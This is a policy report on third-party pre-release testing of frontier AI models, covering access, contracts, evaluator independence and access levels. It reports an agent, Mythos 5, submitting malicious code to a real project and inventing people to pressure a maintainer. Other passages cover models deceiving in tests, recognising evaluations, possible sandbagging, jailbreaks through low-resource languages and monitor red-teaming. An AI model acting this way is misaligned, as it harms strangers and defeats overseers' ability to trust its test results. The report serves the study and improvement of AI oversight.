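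In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to pressure one of the maintainers, who decide what goes into the project. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases little except human vigilance had prevented it.

UK AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Both choices were common in this kind of testing. Leaving the safeguards on and cutting off internet access would make a test safer, but evaluators would learn less about what a determined attacker could do with the model.

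Mistakes in the set-up contributed to the unsanctioned actions. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible to solve by legitimate means, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. UK AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned action, and stopped the runs within about an hour.

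Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the rate for Mythos 5 as nine of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for UK AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in simulation to investigate the causes. They found that the model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, so testing a different developer's model would not remove the danger.

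Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems, all during evaluations built by a single outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Few developers would have planned for a search of that size when they agreed to a cyber evaluation.

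These incidents affect access because a developer that hands over a model without safeguards depends on the tester to contain it. If the tester fails, strangers may be harmed and news reports will name the developer. Anthropic told Axios that the July incident showed the need for a wider conversation about testing such agents safely (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Anthropic later paused some outside cyber evaluations.

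UK AISI now requires a specific reason to connect an evaluation to the internet and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent while it runs. By October, AISI (2026) had reported extensive work on the security of its test environments. A small evaluator might struggle to afford the same precautions, and developers may come to prefer the few organisations that can.

UK AISI also argues that it exists to uncover behaviour like this before more capable models are widely used. That is fair, since the developers learned something important about their models. But nobody had designed the exercise to test whether a model would deceive strangers, and the strangers had not agreed to take part.

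### What a test is worth: an illustration

A simple calculation shows how the same kind of test can be valuable to one developer and worthless to another. The numbers are invented and could be in millions of dollars.

Suppose a model has a serious flaw with probability p. The developer loses H if it launches the model with the flaw, and fixing the model or delaying the launch costs C. Without a test, the developer can launch and accept an expected loss of pH, or pay C as a precaution. It chooses the smaller, so its expected loss is min(pH, C).

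A perfect test reveals whether the flaw exists. If it does not, the developer launches and loses nothing. If it does, the developer chooses between losing H and paying C, so its expected cost before it knows the result is p·min(H, C). The value of the test is the difference between the two expected costs:

Value = min(pH, C) − p·min(H, C)

| Case | p | H | C | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a test | Value of the test |
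|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw that would cost the developer a lot | 0.05 | 400 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| A flaw that would cost the developer little | 0.3 | 8 | 10 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| The same flaw, with society's whole loss as H | 0.3 | 200 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 7 |

In the first case, launching without a test would cost 20 on average, so an untested model would be delayed at a cost of 10. With the test, the developer needs the delay only one time in twenty. In the second case, the developer would launch even if it knew about the flaw, because the flaw would cost it 8 and fixing it would cost 10. The test is worth nothing to this developer because no result would change its decision to launch.

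The third case involves the same flaw but includes all of society's losses. Without a test, someone who had to bear those losses would delay the launch, at a cost of 10, and would pay 7 to find out whether the delay was necessary. But society gets this benefit only if the test result affects the launch. A developer that considers only its own loss of 8 will launch whatever the tester reports, leaving society with an expected loss of 60. If a rule required developers to prove that a model was free of the flaw before launch, the developer itself would gain 7 from the test, because without it the developer would have to pay for the delay every time.

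A test is worth most to a developer when launching and delaying look equally good. With H at 400 and C at 10, that happens when p is 2.5%, and the test is worth 9.75. If p is only 0.1%, the value falls to 0.39, because the developer would launch anyway and would nearly always be right.

That assumes the developer knows p, the chance of a flaw. Suppose it believes p is 0.1% when it is really 5%. It will value the test at 0.39 and probably decline it. If it does, it will launch with a true expected loss of 20, which the test would have reduced to 0.5. A developer that seriously underestimates its risk can therefore see little reason to pay for a test that would show the risk is higher.

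Real tests also miss flaws. In the first case, a test that never raises a false alarm but catches only 60% of flaws is worth 1.7, compared with 9.5 for a perfect one. If it catches only half, it is worth nothing, because the developer would still be doubtful enough to delay even after a clean result. This supports Charnock and colleagues' argument for deeper access. A developer that saves money by giving testers very little access may be paying for a test whose result it cannot use.

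The calculation can also include the cost of access and any gain in trust. If access costs 3 and brings 1 in trust, the developer gains 7.5 in the first case and loses 2 in the second. In the second case, it would agree to the test only if the trust alone were worth more than 3. It would then have good reason to choose a famous tester and a test the model was likely to pass. The developer can also lose trust if the tester publishes something embarrassing.

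The calculation is incomplete. A developer's staff test the model too, so an outside test is worth only what it adds to their results. Nobody has reliable figures for p or H when a risk is new, and the cost of a delay depends on what competitors do. Outside tests also rarely end in a plain yes or no. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra led OpenAI to repair a backup defence without missing a launch date. What a developer learns from one model can also help with the next. The calculation also omits any harm that a test does to strangers, and a developer doing it for itself might do the same.

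### Why access follows the developer's priorities

Harrington and Vermeulen found that outside testing tends to match a company's own risk priorities. There are several possible reasons, and the most favourable to the companies is that they are triaging sensibly. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a check of the developer's own work may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, while a model close to one may also need independent tests. The calculation supports this approach, since a second opinion is worth most when the stakes are high and the decision is close.

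If triage fully explained developers' decisions about access, access would deepen as models became more dangerous, and developers would invite outsiders to examine any serious harm, including harms outside the company's safety framework. Access has widened since 2023 as models have improved, but public and political pressure also grew over that period. There is less evidence that developers invite outsiders to examine harms outside their frameworks. For example, OpenAI named no outside tester for GPT-6 Astra's treatment of teenagers. The Forum's report is also limited as evidence because it describes approaches its members have "used or considered", which could include some they never adopted.

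Even a company with nothing to hide can leave out risks that matter to the public when it prioritizes flaws. If it ranks flaws by how much it would lose from each, it will put the flaw in the second case near the bottom of its list, although society would lose 200 from it.

Another possibility is that there are too few qualified testers, which would help explain why METR and UK AISI have each tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Frontier Model Forum reports that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that people who combine knowledge of AI with expertise in biology or cybersecurity are rare. Companies may also lack staff to deal with outsiders. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) attributes some of the delays in researcher access programmes to companies having backlogs of applications and assigning few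 resources to them.

But a shortage of evaluators does not explain every gap. There are plenty of child psychologists, labour economists and linguists. They may not know how to evaluate an AI model, but neither did many of the specialists OpenAI asked to probe GPT-4. Developers also contribute to the shortage. An evaluator cannot easily prove that it will protect a secret model until a company gives it access to one. Brundage and colleagues add that companies sometimes use evaluators without naming them, which makes it harder for other developers to find and hire them.

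A company concerned about its reputation would choose prestigious testers, publicise their involvement and avoid tests that might go badly. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its access programmes. Convenience could explain this equally well, since busy staff tend to answer people they know. The use of unnamed evaluators is evidence against the reputation explanation, because a company gets little credit for a tester it doesn't name. Anthropic's decision to report a minor sandbox failure that an outside partner had found is also evidence against it, though admitting small faults can make a company look trustworthy. Almost any behaviour fits a concern for reputation, which makes the explanation hard to test.

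The least flattering explanation is that developers avoid research that threatens their business. If so, studies that could support a lawsuit or reveal a trade secret would get the least access, even where the harm was real and experts were available. Longpre and colleagues give the example of an artist who found that Midjourney's image generator had what he and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem", and whose account the company repeatedly suspended. Midjourney warned users in its terms that if they knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

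Harrington and Vermeulen found that the leading developers kept their training data from researchers for legal, reputational and competitive reasons. Research on such data can reveal serious problems. Audits of LAION-5B, a public collection of images used to train some image generators, found racist content and images of child sexual abuse.

Most of this evidence concerns products already on sale, and Midjourney had no known programme of outside testing before release. Some suspensions may have been routine enforcement, since a researcher trying to break a safeguard looks much like a criminal doing the same. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on informal discussions with people who had chosen to do safety research, a skewed sample.

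A developer has more to gain from outside testing for biological and cyberattack risks than for copyright infringement, which may explain why commercially cautious companies invite experts on those risks even though their findings could hold up a launch. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, the danger exists whether or not a tester discovers it, so an outside tester who finds it early reduces the developer's risk. When a model has copied artists' work, however, much of the developer's loss comes only when somebody outside can prove it, so an outside tester may increase the risk. A finding that a model is alarmingly good at hacking also advertises its abilities, unlike a finding that it plagiarises.

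Copyright would therefore be a good subject for a direct test of these explanations. Qualified researchers exist, and they could do much of the testing by prompting an unreleased model and comparing its output with published work. If several developers refused them this access, the companies could hardly blame a shortage of testers or the danger of exposing the model's internals, though they could still argue that other risks were more urgent.

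## Who is invited and on what terms

Most outsiders who test unreleased models get access because a developer approached them or already works with their organisation. Others need a programme they can apply to. OpenAI has invited applications from outside testers at least twice, in 2023 and in December 2024, and closed them within a few months each time.

### The routes in

For GPT-4, OpenAI contacted researchers and industry professionals whose expertise it wanted. Personal invitation is quick and helps a company find rare specialists, such as people who understand both nuclear weapons and language models. It also favours people the staff already know or can easily find.

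In 2023, OpenAI set up the Red Teaming Network, a pool of experts it could call on at any stage of development, to replace some of this one-off recruitment. It looked for expertise in a relevant field, a passion for AI safety, fluency in more than one language and no conflicts of interest, and wanted people from many countries and from underrepresented groups. Applicants did not need technical ability or experience with AI. OpenAI paid members for the projects they joined, which might take as little as five hours a year, and warned them that their work might stay confidential indefinitely.

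Joining OpenAI's network did not guarantee access to a model. The company picked members for each project, so an expert on child safety could belong for a year without testing anything. Applications closed on 1 December 2023, though OpenAI said it might hold further rounds.

The second call, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, let researchers propose their own projects. They could build new evaluations for OpenAI's next models or demonstrate, under controlled conditions, a serious harm that widely used models could not yet cause. The call gave three examples: a comparison of AI agents with human experts at AI research, a test for scheming, and a benchmark for harmful agents. METR and Apollo had already tested OpenAI's o1 model on two of these subjects. A project on eating disorders might have qualified, but the call did not encourage one. Applications closed on 10 January 2025.

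By 2026 the best-documented route to outside testing was a continuing relationship between a developer and a specialist organisation. That spring, METR reviewed one Anthropic risk report and part of another, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. METR also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and later GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer that returns to the same evaluator already knows the evaluator's security arrangements and can compare scores across models, but new evaluators get fewer chances to prove themselves.

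OpenAI still lists both of its calls for applications as closed. It probably continues to invite subject experts personally to panels like the one that tested GPT-5 in 2025. Government institutes have their own agreements with developers.

This shift has narrowed the range of subjects. The Red Teaming Network sought specialists in fields such as anthropology, education and finance, whereas the organisations that return for model after model mostly study biology, cyberattacks, autonomy and scheming. OpenAI also consults a Global Physician Network and an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, but it lists these separately from its outside assessments, and advising a company on mental health is different from testing its next model. Recruitment in 2026 therefore fits Harrington and Vermeulen's finding better than recruitment in 2023 did.

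### How selection shapes the results

OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 system card that its testers disproportionately had advanced education or industry experience, and typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought this had probably affected how they interpreted risks and probed the model's politics and values. It also thought its recruitment favoured the risks that already preoccupied academics and AI companies.

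A flaw found after GPT-4's launch shows what invited testers can miss. In October 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues reported that they could often get past the model's refusals by translating harmful requests into languages with little training text, such as Zulu. They used Google Translate, so OpenAI's testers could have done the same without speaking Zulu. Perhaps none of them thought of it, or nobody had time to try it. People who use such languages every day would have had more reason to wonder how the model handled them.

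The imbalance extends beyond OpenAI. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites Reuel and colleagues' survey of AI social impact evaluations, which found people from the Global South consistently underrepresented among evaluators. OpenAI's 2023 criteria were meant to widen recruitment, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did, because there is no public information on whom OpenAI admitted.

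Longpre and colleagues recorded an impression that personal connections also matter in OpenAI's access programmes. Applicants without connections might hear nothing, because companies had no obligation to reply or to explain a rejection. Longpre and colleagues also describe an effect on people who never apply. Researchers who are unsure how a company will react may choose milder subjects, such as testing a model's text when its images would be more shocking. A company can therefore receive mostly mild proposals even if it hasn't rejected any bolder ones.

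Readers can judge a developer's choice of testers only if they know who the testers were. OpenAI thanked GPT-4's testers by name, while Google DeepMind reported tests of Gemini 1.5 Pro by outside groups without naming them. Anonymity is sometimes justified, since an expert on weaponising pathogens may not want the attention. But readers can't check an anonymous tester's qualifications or look for financial ties to the developer. An anonymous tester also can't easily object in public if the developer's summary leaves out the worst result.

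### The contract, clause by clause

In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its agreements with pre-release testers. Some clauses refer to a "Supplier" and others to a "Researcher", so the extracts probably come from more than one kind of contract, and a given tester may not have agreed to every clause.

Confidential information includes information about OpenAI's business, products and technology, the work the tester produces, and the terms of the agreement. The tester must keep all of this secret and use it only to do the job. These restrictions don't apply to information that is already public, that the tester already had, or that it lawfully received from someone else. A tester who discovers a new jailbreak must therefore keep it secret. The tester also may not tell readers what terms it agreed to unless OpenAI has already published them or gives permission.

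The tester may use its results for research, teaching and academic publication, but not commercially, so a firm that sells reports on AI risk could not sell these findings. The tester either keeps this right or receives it back from OpenAI under a licence, which suggests that OpenAI owns the results under some agreements.

The tester must send OpenAI anything it wants to publish and wait for written approval. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause does not limit the review to those grounds or set a deadline, so OpenAI could in principle hold back a report until well after launch.

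In practice, OpenAI has approved several substantial reports, including METR's and Irregular's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1. SecureBio also published the weakness it found in GPT-6.2 Astra's backup biological defence, so OpenAI evidently allows testers to publish some unflattering results. Outsiders cannot count the reports it has blocked or softened, because a tester bound by these terms could not publish the findings.

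**Unreleased models.** Any output from a model that the public cannot yet use is confidential, along with any work based on it. The clause treats each snapshot separately, according to whether it is public on the planned date of publication. After launch, testers can therefore publish results from the released version without permission, but not results from earlier checkpoints. ARC never had access to the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released, so under these terms it would have needed permission to publish its findings even after launch. Helpful-only models stay private, so results from them always need approval.

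Under one extract, the duty of secrecy ends two years after OpenAI shares the information, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. Two years is a long time in this field. Outside testing of GPT-4 began in the second half of 2022, and OpenAI had launched GPT-4o by the same point in 2024. The same extract lets researchers publish non-commercial work on the public version of a model without approval, so a tester can repeat an experiment after launch and publish the new result. If OpenAI has fixed the flaw by then, the new result won't show it, and the original result will still be confidential. Testers may also disclose what a law or court order requires, provided they try to limit the disclosure.

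*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that an agreement with an evaluator working inside a company should cover access, the handling of information, independence, and legal protection for the evaluator. The extracts from OpenAI's contracts cover the handling of information thoroughly but contain almost nothing on the other three areas, though the full contracts may include more. For its embedded pilots, OpenAI has published protocols that also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, and disputes.

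### Other developers' terms

Anthropic has published criteria for evaluators but not its contract wording. Besides its rule against equity, it wants evaluators to have no financial or operational dependence on the company they evaluate. It has also announced that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. This announcement is a clearer public commitment than a right to ask for approval, but it covers only one evaluator, which has unusually deep access. If other developers also make their contract terms confidential, a fuller comparison will not be possible until they publish them.

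The rules for research on released models are easier to compare because they are public. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of their paper. Even so, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that none of the seven developers in the study offered comprehensive protection. An uninvited researcher could therefore face more legal risk for testing a public chatbot than an invited one would for testing an unreleased model.

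### Money and free computing

OpenAI offers to compensate its assessors with money, API credits that let them run its models for free, or both. METR accepts the credits but not the money. METR says it has never taken funding from AI companies and that it declines donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. Its income comes mainly from donations by foundations and individuals, with some from public bodies. METR says that independent funding leaves it free to pursue the most promising research and helps keep its work accurate.

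The free use still has value to METR, which receives large numbers of free tokens (the units in which companies charge for model use) and spends them on research and engineering as well as on evaluations. Free tokens for evaluations are hard to object to, since METR's donors would otherwise have to pay the company being evaluated. Tokens for general research are closer to a grant, because METR would otherwise have to buy them, and a company could stop supplying them.

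SecureBio decides case by case whether to take payment for an assessment. It asks some companies to cover the cost, accepts no money from others, and discloses the arrangement in each public report. It never accepts payment that depends on what it finds.

Few evaluators could follow METR's example. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many are small and could easily come to depend on the companies they assess. It is even harder for individuals. A salaried professor can give a company ten unpaid hours, but a freelance translator probably can't. If nobody took payment, an even larger share of testers would come from the universities and well-funded organisations that already dominate.

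### Can an invited tester be independent?

Critics object that the developer chooses the tester, often pays for the work, approves the report and decides whether to invite the same tester again. Even if nobody asks for a favourable result, an evaluator whose reputation depends on access to new models has a reason to phrase its criticism gently, and may do so without noticing. Longpre and colleagues point to research on auditing, where it is well known that conflicts of interest arise when auditors are not chosen independently.

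Developers reply that this testing requires secrecy because of the risk of leaks. Anthropic shows evaluators information that it cannot make public and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. Evaluators also have their own procedures for preventing leaks. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they use a codename for it. A company would be reckless to give an unreleased model to anyone who refused such precautions. There is also a practical case for paying evaluators, because skilled people need an income and donors will not fund every test.

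This reply justifies secrecy about a dangerous capability or a training method, but it is a much weaker defence of a secret contract. Telling readers that a developer had the right to block a report lets them take that into account without helping attackers or competitors. A developer also doesn't need an open-ended right of approval, since it could protect itself with a right to remove specified kinds of information by a set date.

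SecureBio lets developers see its reports before publication and mark confidential business information for removal, but they have no authority to remove a poor result. If SecureBio redacts anything, it tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. It also publishes its own report alongside the developer's so readers can compare the two.

These principles are hard to reconcile with the contract terms that OpenAI published. An evaluator can promise never to let a developer hide bad findings and still sign an agreement that forbids publication without the developer's consent. Only the contract would be enforceable in a dispute, so the evaluator's options would be to negotiate different terms before signing or to refuse the next job.

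### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's *Governance* says that organisation founded and chairs, published a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. It sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent and includes a checklist. SecureBio helped to write it and groups the main conditions under five headings:

- **Access and resources.** The evaluator needs enough access to reach a sound judgement, and should tell readers if it did not get it. SecureBio asks for a version close to the one customers will use and another without safeguards. (The standard also deals with time.)
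- **Conflicts of interest.** The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts.
- **Control of the analysis.** The evaluator chooses its methods, interprets the evidence and writes its own conclusions.
- **Transparency.** Readers should learn which tests the evaluator ran, on which versions of the model, and with what results.
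- **Sensitive information.** The evaluator may withhold dangerous details and protected intellectual property.

Most of the contract protects the developer from the tester, but SecureBio adds its own safeguards against a developer that trains a model to pass. It keeps some test questions entirely private and checks whether models do worse on them than on the questions it has shared. It also plants identifying text in its tests to detect leaks, and it gives developers only summary scores, which makes it harder to train a model on particular questions.

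AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest have drawn the most criticism. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the checklist question covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well, and PNAS goes back 48 months. The standard also bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator. It does not expressly bar that company's competitors from doing so, although evaluators must disclose any stake a competitor holds.

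Bak-Coleman reports that when METR assessed Anthropic before Anthropic's IPO, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No". METR itself disclosed the discussions, which the question did not require. In another case, a former OpenAI employee who had moved to METR worked on a report covering OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job.

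Neither case shows that anyone changed a finding. Former employees may also be among the few people who know a company's weaknesses, so a ban on hiring them would deprive evaluators of useful expertise. Disclosure takes almost no effort, though, and the standard could easily require it for past jobs, consulting work and pending offers. The standard could also reasonably require people to step aside while they negotiate for a job with the company they are evaluating, which would rarely exclude more than one or two people from a project.

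No checklist can stop evaluators from hoping to be invited back. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September, goes further on commercial ties. It says that evaluators inside companies should have no other significant business with those companies and should keep full editorial control. It also asks companies to use several evaluation organisations and let them report where they disagree. That would help even if every evaluator wanted to return, because a lenient report would look odd next to a severe one, though the company would still choose all the evaluators.

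### Letting somebody else choose

Several proposals would let an outside body choose the researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers let universities, government bodies or civil society organisations approve them. Each partner would receive its own access to the developer's systems, admit the people it trusted and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan plays a similar role in social media, as an intermediary for independent researchers who want Meta's user data. The National AI Research Resource, an American government programme, already distributes computing credits from AI companies and could run a pilot.

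Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that, under their proposal, companies might choose only a handful of partners and leave out their critics. The proposal also suits public models better than unreleased ones. A university can vouch for 200 researchers who will use a public chatbot, but a developer preparing a launch will not want 200 people to know what its next model can do. For pre-release testing, the university might instead nominate five people from a pool it had already vetted.

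Liang and colleagues' review board and Harrington and Vermeulen's independent body would have more influence over what gets studied, because they could recommend projects that no safety framework covers. They would still need the developer's consent, so their main power would be to publish their recommendations and the developer's answers.

Other proposals focus on money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would have one body accredit and fund evaluators. The plan in Tech Policy Press is also meant to keep assessors from depending financially on the companies they test. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats separating "who pays from who evaluates" as a distinct question. Pooled funding would make it easier for a small evaluator to stay in business after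 publishing unfavourable results, but it would not get that evaluator access to the next model. Organisations such as METR, which already refuse company money, depend on developers more for access than for funding.

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act leaves the company less discretion. It covers the largest online platforms and search engines, and lets researchers apply to a national regulator for data that would help them study serious risks to society. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show they can keep the data secure, and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves an application, it sends the company a request for the data and explains its reasons. The company then has 15 days to ask for a change, on the grounds that it lacks the data or that access would seriously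 endanger security or trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the researchers' need. The regulator decides whether to change the request.

A similar scheme for unreleased models would reverse the current arrangement, where researchers have to persuade the company to give them access. The law would define the risks, so researchers could study harm to teenagers even if OpenAI's framework didn't track it. Article 40 also gives platforms no right to approve researchers' conclusions before publication.

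Timing is the main obstacle. SecureBio had about three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra before launch, and the exchange over a single Article 40 request could use up most of that. A regulator could solve this by vetting people and projects in advance, so that a company only had to open the accounts when a model was ready. Security would be harder. A leak of platform data can do serious harm, but a helpful-only model could help a malicious user build a weapon, so regulators would probably approve few people for the deepest access. Many studies would not need it. For example, a researcher studying how a new chatbot talks to a distressed 15-year-old could learn a good deal from the version customers are about to get.

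## What testers are given: model versions, internals and information

By default, OpenAI gives testers the version that customers are about to get. It provides more, such as a helpful-only model or unpublished information, "when the evaluations necessitate it". OpenAI decides when they do, so it influences which risks outsiders test and how deeply they can test them.

### What each kind of access makes measurable

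Testing the finished product shows what an ordinary customer would experience. A tester can count how often it refuses, check whether a known jailbreak still works, or see how it answers a distressed teenager. But Charnock and colleagues point out that safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and that limits on the number of requests may leave a tester with too few results for reliable statistics.

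Other versions let testers examine the model without some of its safeguards. Switching off the classifiers shows how well the model's own training works as a safeguard. A helpful-only model shows what someone could get from the model after getting past every refusal, but it is a poor guide to how the product behaves. For example, Apollo ran 26 evaluations designed to provoke deception in the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the ordinary model acted deceptively in roughly 4% of runs and the helpful-only model in 28%.

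The chain of thought can help a tester tell whether a model cannot do a task or is holding back. METR used an automated monitor to check the reasoning from 789 runs of GPT-5 and found no clear evidence of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). METR's staff also read some of the reasoning themselves. They noticed that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested and once correctly named the METR exercise it was working on, which they would probably have missed if they had seen only the answers.

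However, the written reasoning is not a complete record. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an experiment in which models could use clues to answer questions they could not feasibly answer otherwise. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, the reasoning almost always showed that it had used one. If a model can use a clue without reasoning in writing, its use of the clue may not appear in the record.

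Access to output probabilities helps testers measure rare behaviour. A tester who sees only the answers has to ask the same thing many times to estimate how likely each answer is. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries. A tester who asks 100 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it, and would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester with access to the probabilities can calculate the chance directly by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This is harder with a model that reasons before answering, because the chance of each answer then depends on the reasoning the model happened to write.

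Fine-tuning a model on the tester's own examples can bring out abilities that prompting does not, and it simulates what an attacker could do with a stolen model. It also makes testers less dependent on the developer, who would otherwise have to make a good helpful-only version for them. METR thinks evaluations may need stronger fine-tuning as models approach dangerous levels of ability.

Some tests require access to activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a request. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in these numbers that occur when a model is lying. With full access, they can also change the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes.

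Testers can learn things from a developer's documents that they cannot learn by prompting the model. Charnock and colleagues list four subjects for such documents: the training data, the set-up in which customers will use the model, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it asked OpenAI about the assumptions behind the evaluation. OpenAI stated that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, that it knew of no technique that would drastically improve performance, and that it had no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR said this background made it much more confident than it had been in earlier pre-release evaluations, but it could not confirm OpenAI's statements just by querying the model.

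### The same tasks for two versions of GPT-5

SecureBio gave the same biology tasks to a safeguarded and a helpful-only version of GPT-5. Some were exam questions, and others were longer pieces of work, such as design problems. The table shows some of the scores as percentages of the maximum.

| Task | Safeguarded version | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|
| Virology exam | 41.4 | 37.7 |
| Human pathogen exam | 53.7 | 42.9 |
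| Molecular biology exam | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| DNA fragment design | Refused | 97.5 |
| Fragment design that also evades order screening | Refused | 57.9 |
| Long virology design problem | Refused | 82.5 |

SecureBio could have learned little about the model's ability from the refusals alone. The helpful-only version's score on fragment design shows that GPT-5 could do the task, so the refusals were keeping users from getting real help.

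The refusals also show that the safeguards worked on SecureBio's prompts, but other prompts might have got a different result. A model that answered a particular prompt one time in five would still have about an 11% chance of refusing it ten times in a row. Attackers are likely to reword a request that fails. UK AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame GPT-5's refusals without making its answers worse. OpenAI's monitoring flagged most of the resulting content, but one jailbreak evaded every layer of protection, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the card.

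A low score from a helpful-only model is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability or be sandbagging, the evaluator may have used poor prompts, or the training that removed the refusals may have damaged the model's abilities. Damage is a realistic possibility because the helpful-only version scored about 11 points lower than the safeguarded one on the exam's human pathogens questions. But the two versions were dated 13 days apart, so other changes might explain the gap. A cautious evaluator would test both versions wherever the safeguarded one answers and treat the higher score as a minimum estimate of ability.

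### Three levels of access

The debate about how much access testers need is older than most of the current evaluation programmes. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager reviewed published AI research and interviewed researchers about the access they used. They distinguished five kinds of access: sampling a model's answers, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying those internals, and getting background material such as training data or related models of different sizes.

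At that time, most evaluations required only sending a model many prompts, preferably after some fine-tuning. Researchers doubted that this would be enough for future models. Work on interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internals, already needed much more access. Some researchers had dropped projects because they could not access a suitable model. Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build "research APIs", interfaces that would give trusted researchers the minimum access their work required.

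In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues made a stronger case for deep access. As Charnock and colleagues summarise it, testing with prompts alone had proved unreliable for detecting jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour), while access to a model's internals greatly increased the range of methods an evaluator could use. Casper also co-wrote the paper by Charnock and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent support for this view.

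Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. They classify model access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Their black-box category includes even helpful-only versions, checkpoints and the chain of thought, because a tester with all of these still sees only text that the model produces. They then combine the three parts into access levels, AL1 to AL3, each adding to the one before.

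| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested situation | A minor update, or a new model that poses little severe risk | A significant jump in ability | A step change in ability where the launch depends on the results, or where secure tools can support white-box access |
| Model access | Black-box: answers, chain of thought, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, and classifiers on or off | Grey-box: also output probabilities, fine-tuning on the tester's data, and the classifiers' responses | White-box: also full activations, custom training objectives, and direct access to the classifiers |
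| Information | The product's built-in instructions, an outline of the training data, statements about internal tests, and how the safeguards work | Also tool settings and detailed test methods | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports, and filter thresholds |

Charnock and colleagues match these levels to standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They think companies could already offer AL2 safely. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, one whose developer keeps its weights (learned numerical values) private. They worked from public information, so private arrangements may have gone further.

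Under the scheme, a developer has to choose an access level before outsiders have measured the model's ability, so it must rely on its own early tests to decide whether the model is a minor update or a significant jump. If those tests miss a dangerous ability, the developer may choose AL1, which gives outsiders the least chance of finding it.

Deep access to the model also does not guarantee that a company's statements are true. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They place the best current practice at the lowest level. Auditors at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

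### Experiments on deeper access

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports tests on language models whose makers had tried to remove or suppress certain abilities. The researchers attacked some of these models with prompts and by modifying their weights or activations. The success of some of these modifications correlated with the success of prompt attacks that the researchers had set aside for comparison. An evaluator who can modify a model may therefore get some warning of weaknesses to untried prompts, although a correlation across models does not prove that any particular model has such a weakness.

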